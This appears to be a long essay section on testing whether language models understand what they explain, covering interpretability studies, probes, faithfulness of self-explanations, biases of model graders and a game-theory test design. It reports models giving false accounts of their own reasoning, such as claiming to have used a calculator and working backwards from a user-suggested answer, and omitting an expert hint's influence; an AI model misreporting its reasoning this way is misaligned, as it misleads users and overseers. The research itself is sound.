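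The models also did better when feedback from the checker showed which steps had failed. The share of accepted proofs rose from 56 to 80 percent, and Luna's rose from 41 to 74 percent. A mathematician who can fix an error that a colleague points out understands the proof better than one who can't, but someone who relies on the colleague to find every error hasn't shown that they could find them alone.

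### When a gap is evidence about understanding

Researchers can easily create a gap between producing and recognising good answers without changing the model, because subtle wrong options make recognition look weak and absurd ones make it look strong. A fair comparison therefore needs two tasks that are about equally hard. Researchers can have people do both and choose pairs of tasks on which they do equally well. They can also use models' actual mistakes on a problem as the wrong options for that problem, as Jiang and colleagues did, though strong models then face harder options than weak ones.

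The tests of producing and recognising answers also have to match in format, and lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions are only one reason. Recalling the one right answer is harder than giving any one of a thousand acceptable answers. If a model reasons in writing before one task but has to answer at once in the other, the comparison mostly measures the effect of reasoning time. Chen and colleagues found a gap for GPT-5.1 on simple rules that nearly vanished once the model could reason.

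Even when the two tasks are well matched, people may show a similar gap between producing answers and recognising them. Most people are better at recognising facts than at recalling them, and mathematicians sometimes overlook errors in papers they referee. To learn whether a model's gap is unusual, researchers need to find people who can produce answers at the model's level and test those same people on recognition. *The Generative AI Paradox* compared models with people but used different people for the two tasks. Kong and colleagues matched the problems but tested only models. Ospanov and colleagues tested experts as judges but didn't ask them to write the proofs.

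If a model can recognise good answers but not produce them, that is weak evidence against understanding, because a lack of skill or a failure of memory can explain it. Producing good answers but failing to recognise them is stronger evidence, since a person who writes a correct proof normally knows why each step is there. Suppose a model proves a theorem but then, with plenty of time to reason, accepts the same proof with an essential step removed. If mathematicians who can prove the theorem nearly always notice the missing step, the model's proof is much weaker evidence of understanding than theirs.

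## Why explaining and doing can come apart inside a model

The experiments described so far compared one kind of output with another, such as a model's proofs with its verdicts on proofs. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, can sometimes compare an output with the computation that produced it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one example, the model added 36 and 59 correctly but then described its method incorrectly.

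### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A model turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations, which each layer of the network reads and changes. These numbers are hard to interpret because a unit usually responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network that roughly reproduces the model's computation using units they call features, which often respond to one nameable thing each, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, they can graph which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer. They can test the graph by suppressing features in the original model and seeing what it writes.

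For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel pathways. One estimated the size of the sum: features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. The other used only the last digits, like a memorised addition table. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be off by almost 5 in either direction and still give the right answer, so the model doesn't need to carry anything.

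The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. Its reply was that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, none of which corresponded to carrying a one. The reply correctly described the model combining the 6 and the 9, but the rest described a different method.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through whatever internal changes made its predictions of sums more accurate. Nothing in that process required its explanation to match its method. When someone asks how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method because that is what an explanation is most likely to contain.

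This is good evidence against trusting a model's account of its own working, but much weaker evidence about whether the model understands arithmetic. A student might add 59 to 36 by adding 60 and taking away 1, then write down the carrying method because the teacher expects it. The teacher would be wrong to conclude that the student doesn't understand addition. It matters more whether the method the student used also works on other sums.

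Claude also uses its last-digit feature in text where no sum is written out. The feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

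Other models also use general methods that schools don't teach. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B. According to Queloz and Beckmann, the module consists of only 28 neurons and handles ordinary sums and calendar questions. To find the month eight months after June, the model converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating these helices.

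*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that models rely on a less general method for addition, a rule of thumb that looks only one digit ahead. The first digit of 147 + 255 depends on whether the tens carry. The tens add up to 9, so they carry only if the ones do, and the ones are two digits away. Looking one digit ahead works fairly well for two numbers but fails for longer lists, where carrying is more complicated. A single correct sum doesn't show whether a model uses a rule like this or a method more like Llama's.

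### Many mechanisms at once

Queloz and Beckmann argue that the addition case is typical. In their view, a language model's output comes from many mechanisms running in parallel, some reliable and some not, with nothing controlling them, which they call polyphony. They compare a model to a jury whose members are replaced every morning and can communicate only through notes left on a table. Each day's jurors stand for a layer of the network, and the final verdict stands for the next word. The verdict sounds like one person's opinion even though no juror ever had the whole case in mind.

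Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms for almost every prompt they examined. When Claude completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one pathway goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another goes straight from Dallas to Austin. Mechanisms can also replace each other. When researchers suppressed a component that copies the right name into a sentence in GPT-2, a small older model, components in later layers copied it instead.

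If a model uses separate mechanisms to explain long division, do it and find mistakes in it, a good explanation shows only that the mechanism for explaining works.

Their view also affects what a failure shows. A model may lack any sound mechanism for a task, but Queloz and Beckmann list four ways in which it can have one and still get the task wrong:

- **The mechanism isn't activated.** One Llama 3 model does arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb that respond only to numbers in certain ranges.
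- **The model applies it wrongly.** The mechanism is active, but works from a mistaken picture of the case.
- **Other mechanisms outvote it.** Models sometimes fail to balance opening and closing brackets because unreliable mechanisms swamp reliable ones. When researchers amplified the reliable ones, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100 percent.
- **The model runs out of computation.** A model that has to answer at once can do only a fixed amount of work before it produces the next word.

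Their example of a wrongly applied mechanism is a model of taxi routes. In 2024, a group that included Vafa, who also worked on the potemkin study, trained a small network to predict a Manhattan taxi's next turn from its starting point, destination and earlier turns. Its turns were nearly always legal. But some of its routes implied streets that could not exist, and it did much worse when the researchers forced the taxi to turn away from its destination three quarters of the time. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real street map.

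Queloz, Beckmann and a colleague later examined the network's activations and recovered an accurate map of Manhattan. They traced the errors to the mechanism that tracks the taxi's position on the map. On long or diverted trips, the position signal became too weak, noise built up, and the model sometimes acted as if it were at a different intersection. Because the model already had an accurate map, fixing the errors required a better way of tracking position.

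Success at a task can also be misleading evidence of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that reliably classified film reviews as positive or negative, partly by using actors' names. When researchers replaced an actor's name with one that usually appeared in the opposite kind of review, the model often reversed its classification.

### What went wrong in the ABAB poem

GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then filled in "soft" as a rhyme for "out". Mancoridis and colleagues called this an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann object that something in GPT-4o must have produced the correct explanation and the model's later judgement that the two words don't rhyme, so the apparent understanding had some basis.

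Any of the four failures could have produced the mistake. The model's knowledge of rhyme may have been inactive when it filled the gap, or it may have matched the third line with the wrong partner. The endings "frost" and "lost" may have influenced its choice more than "out" did. Or it may have needed time to try a few words, as a person would. GPT-4o might also have had no reliable mechanism for finding a rhyme under these conditions, and we can't rule that out from its answers alone.

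Claude 3.5 Haiku, from the same period as GPT-4o, had a mechanism for rhyming. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a first line ending in "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the model then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found this kind of planning in about half the poems they examined. In the ABAB task, the rest of the third line was already written, so a model that usually plans its rhymes in advance could not have done so. Applying this explanation to GPT-4o is only a guess, because outsiders cannot inspect its activations.

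If we can blame any mistake on a sound mechanism that failed to take effect, no mistake will ever count as evidence that a model lacks understanding. Queloz and Beckmann partly avoid this problem by making understanding depend on control. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case only if a sound mechanism produces the output. By that standard, GPT-4o did not understand what it was doing when it wrote "soft", whatever other mechanisms it contained.

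### Is the split built into the architecture?

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that the basic design of models lets them explain things they can't do. Asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger. Yet it could explain how to compare decimals, and it got the same comparison right when using it as a teaching example.

Zhang argues that a model learns what "9.11" means from every context in which it occurs, including dates and software versions, so the number never acquires a purely mathematical meaning. Even if it did, Zhang argues, the parts of the network that have to produce a result can't multiply exactly, so they store patterns of questions and answers instead. In Zhang's account, a well-learned explanation can't make up for this, because training treats both explanations and calculations as text to predict and never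 teaches the model to use one to guide the other.

To support the last step, Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as an instruction, an equation and a sentence containing the result. Inside Llama 2, the instructions clustered separately from the equations and sentences. But "first break one number into parts" and "56 × 76 = 4256" share almost no words, so they would probably fall into different clusters even if the model used one mechanism for both.

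Zhang also goes too far in claiming that multiplication lies outside the class of problems that a transformer, the network design behind these models, can solve without intermediate steps. Complexity theorists showed in the 1980s that circuits of the relevant class can multiply whole numbers. A model may still fail to learn such a circuit, but that would be a problem with its training, which can be changed.

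Zhang predicts that the separation between instruction and execution will persist in reasoning models. The evidence from newer models is mixed. DeepSeek R1 could simulate a machine far better than it could name the causes of what the machine did, but written reasoning almost closed GPT-5.1's gap between judging words and listing them. Zhang also predicts that models will consistently fail on unfamiliar formats. But in November 2026, the strongest model that Wang and colleagues tested wrote acceptable proofs for nearly all the program pairs, in languages designed to be unfamiliar.

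Zhang could answer that written steps and tools only get around the limit, and the analysis explicitly concerns models without them. This is partly true. Solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and models do much better if they may write a short program that prints the moves than if they have to list them themselves. But a person would prefer the program too. Few people can multiply 43 by 78 at a glance, but we still say that people who need a pencil can multiply.

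Zhang also argues that a model can't reliably tell when to reason step by step or use a tool. The version of Qwen3-235B without a thinking stage fits this description because it often judged correctly that a task needed tools and then acted wrongly. The version with a thinking stage rarely made this mistake. Queloz and Beckmann report a 2026 experiment that may explain why reasoning helps. Researchers trained a simple classifier to decide whether a base model should next plan, check or backtrack, and adjusted the model's activations to match. This closed most of the gap between the base model and a fully trained reasoning model. The base model could already make each move but not at the right times, so its weakness looks more like poor coordination than a fixed limit.

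### What a probe finds and what the model answers

If a model contains knowledge that doesn't reach its answers, researchers should be able to find it. They often look with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict some property of the input from the model's activations. Basu, Patel and colleagues used probes on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, in *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026). They gave the model 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The best probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 98.2 percent, but the model's written answers flagged only 65 of the hazards, or 45.1 percent. Basu and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first and report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

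The two figures measure different things:

AUROC = P(a random hazard gets a higher score than a random harmless case)

sensitivity = hazards flagged / all hazards

The probe's 98.2 percent is an AUROC, which measures how well it ranks the cases regardless of the cutoff between hazardous and harmless, while the model's 45.1 percent is a sensitivity, which depends heavily on that cutoff. A system that flagged only the most extreme cases could rank every hazard above every harmless case, for an AUROC of 100 percent, and still flag only 45 percent of the hazards. It is fairer to compare accuracy on the 400 cases, which was 96 percent for the probe and 70 percent for the model's answers, a gap of 26 points.

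Part of that gap comes from the scoring. A program searched the model's answers for phrases such as "call your doctor". But the prompt said that a care coordinator had passed on the message, so the model often recommended contacting the patient's provider, and the program missed this wording. With a better list of phrases, the model's measured sensitivity rose to 72.9 percent.

The probe's score also overstates the model's medical knowledge. At the earliest layer, where the model has barely processed the text, a probe scored 96 percent, so the wording alone was enough to classify most cases. One likely reason is that a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that only detected the physician's style would classify 80 percent of the cases correctly and have an AUROC of about 83 percent.

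Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the model by changing its activations. Their best method got the model to flag 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. Another method, which set 20 features associated with hazards to the levels they had in correctly flagged cases, changed no answers. The researchers conclude that current methods can't turn a model's knowledge into better answers. But these results would also make sense if the model doesn't use the information the probe found. The 39 hazards it still missed under the better reading may include some that it had detected internally, but the study doesn't show which.

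### When an account draws on the real cause

Some explanations that models give of their own reasoning are true. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain to Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were already active when it named the symptom. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

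Written reasoning can also match the computation, but it doesn't always. When the same model had to take the square root of 0.64, it did compute it. When it needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't work out directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one. In another version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Because the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote 0.8 for the cosine.

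Even a model's true account of its reasoning may be true by coincidence. A medical textbook would give the same reason for asking about visual disturbances, so the model could have produced that reason without drawing on whatever led to its answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks what evidence would rule this out. The September 2026 study added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three small models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When the models were asked why they had chosen it, 0.4 to 6.4 percent of their explanations mentioned the expert.

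An explanation that doesn't mention the expert could have come from a computation that ignored the expert's opinion, or from one that used it without naming it. To tell these apart, Eftekharizadeh changed the models' internal record of which option the expert had named, and measured whether the explanation shifted as it would if the sentence itself had changed. Any change to a model's activations may disturb what it writes, so the study compared the effect with that of a control:

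specificity = effect of changing the record − effect of a matched change with no information about the expert's choice

In Llama-3.2-3B, the researcher could reconstruct the record very accurately from the activations. Changing the record had a measurable effect, but it was only 0.28 percent as large as the effect of changing the sentence. A control built the same way from scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 percent of the record's effect. None of the three models passed the test. A fourth passed one version of it, but the changes to its record were about 3 to 12 times as large as those in the controls, which could explain the result.

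Eftekharizadeh concludes that these models' use of the real cause is "not established", so they may still use it. The methods could have missed a route that involves several positions in the text at once. The models also had to explain an answer the researcher had assigned, even when they had resisted the expert's suggestion. By the same standard, to show that Claude's account of a sum draws on its real method, a researcher would have to change that method inside the model, keep the question and answer the same, and find that the account changed to match.

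People would fail many tests like this. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and 12 percent chose the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. People are better at describing procedures they do step by step, and most could say correctly whether they had carried a one when adding. Claude's false account of its addition is therefore more surprising than a model's failure to mention an expert's influence, which resembles the shoppers' failure to mention position.

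### How far the evidence reaches

Most of these findings come from small or old models. Eftekharizadeh's models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. Queloz and Beckmann treat the results as proof of what transformers can contain, and cite evidence that larger networks tend to form more general procedures. This evidence makes it more likely that the strongest models of 2026 contain sound mechanisms, but it doesn't show that those models use them reliably.

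The methods also miss a great deal. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Their graphs describe the imitation network, which leaves out part of what the model does, so Claude could have carried the one somewhere they couldn't see. The most plausible reading is still that Claude's account of the addition was false, because the pathways they found are enough to produce 95.

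Lindsey and colleagues found that a faithful description of what a model does would need an enormous graph even for simple prompts, so they present simplified pathways. They call their method a stepping stone and expect to use quite different methods in future. They also warn that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only weak evidence that it is safe, because the method could easily miss a problem. For the same reason, failing to find a sound mechanism behind an answer is only weak evidence that the model has none.

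## How to test for understanding when explanations are cheap

Most people who rely on a model can't inspect its activations, so they have to judge it by what it writes. Whether a written test helps them depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability its designers say it measures. Mancoridis and colleagues list several reasons tests of models often fall short: a high score may come from shortcuts, there may be too few questions to support a comparison, and an average can hide serious failures.

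A test can be valid for one claim and not for another. A written driving exam is a good test of whether someone knows the road signs but a poor test of whether they can park. Similarly, someone may ask a model for explanations to show that it explains well, that people can rely on it for a particular job, or that it understands the subject.

Good explanations are direct evidence that a model explains well. A school that wants a tutoring program should therefore check that the program's explanations are correct, and it needn't settle what understanding is. It should also test the students, because a good explanation doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from it. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (Cho, 2026) cites a field experiment in which students with access to GPT-4 did better on practice problems but scored 17 percent lower than other students on an exam they took without it.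 A version with safeguards largely avoided this harm. The learner's behaviour matters too. In *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), asking a model for help was associated with larger gains in confidence among users who showed insight during the conversation, but with smaller gains among those who didn't.

The best evidence that people can rely on a model for a job, such as choosing treatments or checking proofs, is how well it does on realistic cases of that job. Its explanations are much weaker evidence. A test supports the claim that a model understands a concept only if it covers several uses of the concept, including some that are unlikely to have been in the training data.

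### Why readers are easily satisfied

In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) showed 149 trainee primary-school teachers one of two videos about force. The correct video explained that a force makes an object accelerate, and that an object can keep moving at a steady speed without one. The other video presented a common misconception, that a moving object has force stored inside it and stops when the force runs out. This misconception fits everyday experience quite well. Both videos lasted a little over two minutes and had the same speaker and drawings.

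The viewers then answered nine questions, each with two correct options and two that matched the misconception. They also rated whether the video was correct and clear, whether they had understood the concept, and whether they needed to learn more. The scale for these beliefs ran from 1, the strongest belief that they had understood, to 5, the weakest.

| | Correct video | Misleading video |
|---|---|---|
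| Score for correct answers (0 to 1), before and after | 0.45, 0.63 | 0.48, 0.50 |
| Score for misconceptions (0 to 1), before and after | 0.33, 0.35 | 0.34, 0.65 |
| Belief that one has understood (1 to 5) | 1.71 | 1.66 |

Viewers found the misleading video as convincing as the correct one, though Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected them to find it more convincing. The viewers knew little physics, and a physicist would have noticed the mistake at once. But people who ask a model to explain something often know little about the subject too.

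Technical words can make an empty explanation more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, report nine experiments with 6,698 people. In one example, the question was why some candy gives off light when crushed, and a circular answer said only that crushing it can produce light. People found this answer more satisfying when it also mentioned colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves, although it still didn't explain how crushing leads to light. Even made-up jargon had this effect, but jargon didn't improve ratings of explanations that spelled out every step. Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. The effect shrank when readers tried to answer a follow-up question or to explain the phenomenon themselves.

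Readers also trust a model's answer more when its explanation is longer or begins with "I am sure". Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by having people estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, they rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 54 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence. Guessing would give 50 percent. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which are all old by now, but the result is mainly about the readers.

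Confident wording can be useful if it is accurate. The models' internal probabilities for their answers separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people did, at about 75 to 78 percent. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgements improved.

### Models as graders

Researchers often use a model as the grader because it is cheap, but models also favor certain styles. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or agreement with the user. Three model judges chose the more flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The researchers also tested reward models, which score answers during training, and found that their scores disagreed with the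 majority of people in more than half the comparisons that involved jargon or vagueness. A vague answer might be that exercise "supports health", with no mention that it reduces fat around the organs and so lowers the risk of diabetes.

Model judges differ in their preferences. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured answers with added filler, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred concise ones. All five judges usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete, so they weren't reacting to length alone. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for a confident, authoritative tone, even when the content is wrong, as a known bias of model judges.

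The biases have also changed over time. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested two language models from 2024 and five from 2026 as judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five newer models penalized them, and often stopped choosing the better of two answers once it was padded. Swapping the order of the answers often changed the older models' verdicts but had little effect on the newer ones. Rewriting an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone still affected the newer models as much as the older ones. Some of this effect may be reasonable, because an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear.

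A tester should therefore check a judge for bias by giving it pairs of answers that differ only in style and seeing whether its verdicts change. This is safer than correcting for bias on the assumption that all models rate long answers higher. It also helps to grade an explanation against a short list of required points, and to rely mostly on tasks that a program can check.

### Six tasks for one concept

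The concept of a strictly dominant strategy in game theory suits a test of understanding because a program can check most of the answers. A strategy is strictly dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than any of their other strategies, whatever the other players do. In game A, Ann chooses a row and Ben a column. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| Game A | Ben plays Left | Ben plays Right |
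|---|---|---|
| Ann plays Top | 4, 2 | 6, 3 |
| Ann plays Bottom | 3, 5 | 5, 1 |

Top is strictly dominant for Ann, since 4 is more than 3 and 6 is more than 5. Ben has no dominant strategy, because Right gives him a higher payoff if Ann plays Top and Left gives him a higher payoff if she plays Bottom.

In game B, Top gives Ann 9 against Left and 1 against Right, while Bottom gives her 8 and 6. Neither strategy is dominant. Someone who looks for the largest payoff will wrongly call Top dominant, and someone who compares averages will wrongly call Bottom dominant.

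The next table gives one item for each of six tasks. The last column lists a method, other than understanding, that works on easier tasks but would usually fail on the task in that row.

| Task | Sample item | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | What is a strictly dominant strategy? | Not knowing the term |
| Classify | Does Ann have a strictly dominant strategy in game B? (No.) | Picking the largest payoff or the highest average |
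| Construct | Write a game with three strategies each. Ann's middle strategy must be strictly dominant and pay her 2, 7 and 4. Ben must have no dominant strategy. | Copying a textbook game |
| Repair | Change one of Ann's payoffs in game B so that Bottom becomes strictly dominant. (For example, raise the 8 to 10.) | Filling in a template without knowing which comparison matters |
| Predict | In game A, Ann's payoff for Top against Left falls from 4 to 2. Is Top still strictly dominant? (No.) | Repeating the verdict on the original game |
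| Locate the error | "(1) Ann can play Top or Bottom in game B. (2) Against Left, Top pays her 9 and Bottom 8. (3) So Top is better against Left. (4) So Top is her dominant strategy." (Step 4 is wrong.) | Approving any argument with the right vocabulary |

Each task needs many items, and some should have the opposite answer. If every change in the prediction task made a strategy stop being dominant, a model could score perfectly by always answering no. Another item might raise Ben's payoff for Top and Left from 2 to 10. Top is still dominant for Ann, because Ben's payoffs don't affect hers, but Left is now dominant for Ben. Similarly, some of the arguments in the last task should be correct.

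The tester should write the questions and the answer key, because a model that writes its own questions, as in *Explain-Query-Test*, also controls how hard the test is. A program should confirm that every question has a solution.

It would hardly count against a model if it passed all six tasks by following one procedure, comparing Ann's strategies separately for each of Ben's choices, because the concept consists of that comparison. A sceptic could reasonably object that the model might not know what payoffs are or why anyone would want them. The test could partly address this by describing a game in words, such as two bakeries deciding whether to open on Sundays, instead of giving a table of numbers.

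### How to score the answers

Readers should see both the raw score and a score corrected for guessing, which avoids the confusion that rescaled potemkin rates caused. The correction is

corrected score = (raw score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose two models each take the test 120 times, with new games every time, and each gives a correct explanation in 100 of the runs. The next table uses invented numbers for those 100 runs and also includes people who explained the concept correctly. All scores are percentages, with raw scores first and corrected scores in brackets.

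| Task | Chance | Model A | Model B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 50 | 94 (88) | 80 (60) | 92 (84) |
| Construct | 0 | 90 (90) | 88 (88) | 65 (65) |
| Repair | 0 | 91 (91) | 60 (60) | 85 (85) |
| Predict | 50 | 92 (84) | 58 (16) | 90 (80) |
| Locate the error | 20 | 84 (80) | 36 (20) | 72 (65) |

The models explain the concept equally well, but only model A can reliably use it. Model B constructs games well but struggles to predict how a change will affect them. With 100 runs, its 58 percent score on predictions could easily be luck. A teacher might use model B to write exercises, with a program to check them, but shouldn't let it answer students' what-if questions.

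People who understand the concept score no higher than 65 percent on construction, perhaps because they slip when filling in nine cells under several conditions, so a model's score of 65 percent does not by itself show that it lacks understanding. Model B did better than people on construction, with 88 percent, but got only 58 percent when predicting what happens when a payoff changes. That combination is stranger than either score alone, because people who can construct games at all can usually make those predictions.

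The next table shows how often each combination of explanation and prediction occurred across all 120 runs. It includes the runs without correct explanations because they provide a useful comparison.

| | Good explanation, right prediction | Good explanation, wrong prediction | Bad explanation, right prediction | Bad explanation, wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
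| Model B | 58 | 42 | 12 | 8 |

Model A predicted correctly in 92 percent of the runs with a good explanation and in half of the others, so the quality of its explanation was some evidence of whether its prediction would be correct. Model B did about equally well after good explanations (58 percent) and bad ones (60 percent). Twenty runs with bad explanations are too few for a firm conclusion, but a larger study could use this comparison to measure how strong a model's explanations are as evidence. It would also reveal a model that uses the concept well but cannot define it. In half the runs, the tester should ask for the explanation last, because a definition the model has just written may help it with the other tasks.

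Repeating each item helps to separate noise from inconsistency. When Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompts twice, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9 percent of its verdicts on one set of questions. They therefore measured the effect of a change in the prompt as

excess = share of answers that change with the prompt − share that change on a plain repeat

Suppose a model changes 12 percent of its answers when a tester renames Ann and Ben. If it also changes 9 percent when the tester repeats the questions unchanged, the new names account for only about 3 percentage points.

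Testing with new material makes recall less likely. For their classification task, Mancoridis and colleagues used some poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended. In game theory, a tester can use a program to draw new payoffs for every run, or change the numbers in a famous game. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does. If the tester changes the prison sentences so that staying silent is always better, a model that relies on the familiar version will get the answer wrong.

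Finally, a correct verdict can rest on a bad reason. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* recounts that in the 1690s someone asked Isaac Newton which of three dice outcomes was most likely. Newton calculated the right answer, but his verbal explanation would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. Graders should therefore score the reason separately and test it on such variants. In game B, the answer "neither strategy is dominant, because the payoffs are too close" has the right verdict but a useless reason.

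Scoring should also distinguish between kinds of wrong answers. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, for example, counted the answers that fitted the misconception about force. If a model keeps choosing the strategy with the highest average payoff, it probably has a stable but mistaken idea of dominance.

### Asking follow-up questions

Unlike a fixed test, an oral examiner can respond to what a model has just written. Cho designed a program that questions first-year physics students in this way and never teaches them. It asks the student to commit to a prediction, then to explain it in everyday words. It then quotes those words back and changes one thing about the situation.

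In one simulated session, the student is standing on a bus moving at a steady speed, and the program asks whether anything is pushing the student forward. The student correctly answers no and gives a good reason. The program then asks what would happen if the floor were as slippery as ice. One simulated student sticks to the original idea and predicts that nothing would change. Another predicts that they would slide backwards, and concludes that the floor must have been pushing them forward. An ordinary quiz would have given both full marks for their first answer.

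The program records whether the student's first answer was right and whether the student changed it under questioning. It labels a right answer that the student abandoned as "caved", and it notes whether the student corrected a wrong one. Cho gives full marks for a law of motion only if the student explains a correct idea in their own words and sticks to it in the changed case.

For the test to work, the student has to commit to one answer first, because otherwise they can list several possibilities. Only one thing may change, or nobody can tell what caused a new answer. Cho's bus example doesn't fit this rule well, because it removes friction, which isn't on the list of permitted changes. The program also has to respond to right and wrong answers in the same way, or students will look for hints in its replies. When Cho gave the program a list of words of praise to avoid, it praised students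 more. After Cho replaced the list with the principle that students should not be able to tell from a reply whether their answer was right, the praise stopped, at least in a small check of 16 replies.

No real students have used the program. Cho wrote the simulated students and the scoring rules, and the same family of models ran both the program and the students. But the simulations showed that changed cases can expose copied answers. An early version gave 4 of 6 points and a bonus to a simulated student who pasted in textbook text. After Cho added questions that challenged wrong or incomplete answers, the score fell to 0 or 1 in four of six runs and to 3 in the other two.

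The method needs some changes for language models. It is fairer to let a model reason before recording its prediction, and to ask for an explanation only afterwards. Models may also change a correct answer because a follow-up question suggests that the user is dissatisfied. To check for this, the tester can include follow-ups that change something irrelevant, such as Ben's payoffs when the question is about Ann's strategy. If the model changes its correct answers just as often after these follow-ups, it is probably reacting to the questioning rather than to the new case.

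Models are easier to question than students in one respect. A tester can save a conversation after the model has committed to an answer, then restart it from there with a different follow-up each time. With a student, the first follow-up affects their answers to all later ones.

### Asking authors to explain their papers

Conferences now face a similar problem with people. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) observes that AI is producing, almost entirely by itself, a growing number of papers as good as those at major conferences in theoretical computer science. A person can therefore submit a good paper without understanding it. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, requires an author of each paper for its 2027 meeting to explain the work in a video. One reason its program committee gives in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*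 (2026) is that AI has made it much easier to write about important problems without understanding them.

The rule relies on the ordinary inference from explaining to understanding, which has the most support when applied to people. But a recorded explanation gives authors time to prepare, and a model can write the script. An author who reads it out is in much the same position as a student who has memorised the textbook paragraph on tides. The video may still discourage some authors, since submissions are public and carry their names, and few researchers would want to be caught out when a colleague later asks about the work.

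Questioning authors live would be a better test. The public list of submissions had 1,665 entries in November 2026, so ten minutes for each would take about 278 hours, not counting preparation or the second examiner that a fair process would probably need. The conference could save much of this time by asking questions only about papers it plans to accept.

Reviewers or a proof checker can find out whether a proof is correct without the author, so none of this is necessary for that. It matters if a conference also wants to know whether the author can answer questions about the work, teach it and notice when someone misapplies it.

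### Costs and training for the test

The game theory test is fairly cheap because a program can create and grade nearly everything except the explanations and reasons. In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, 1,000 judgements by a 2026 language model cost between 31 cents and about 7 dollars. Typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text, cost at most 20 cents for the same number. But they would be risky for grading explanations, because the accuracy of a typical one fell from 99 to 42 percent when the researchers rewrote the better of two answers in an emotional tone.

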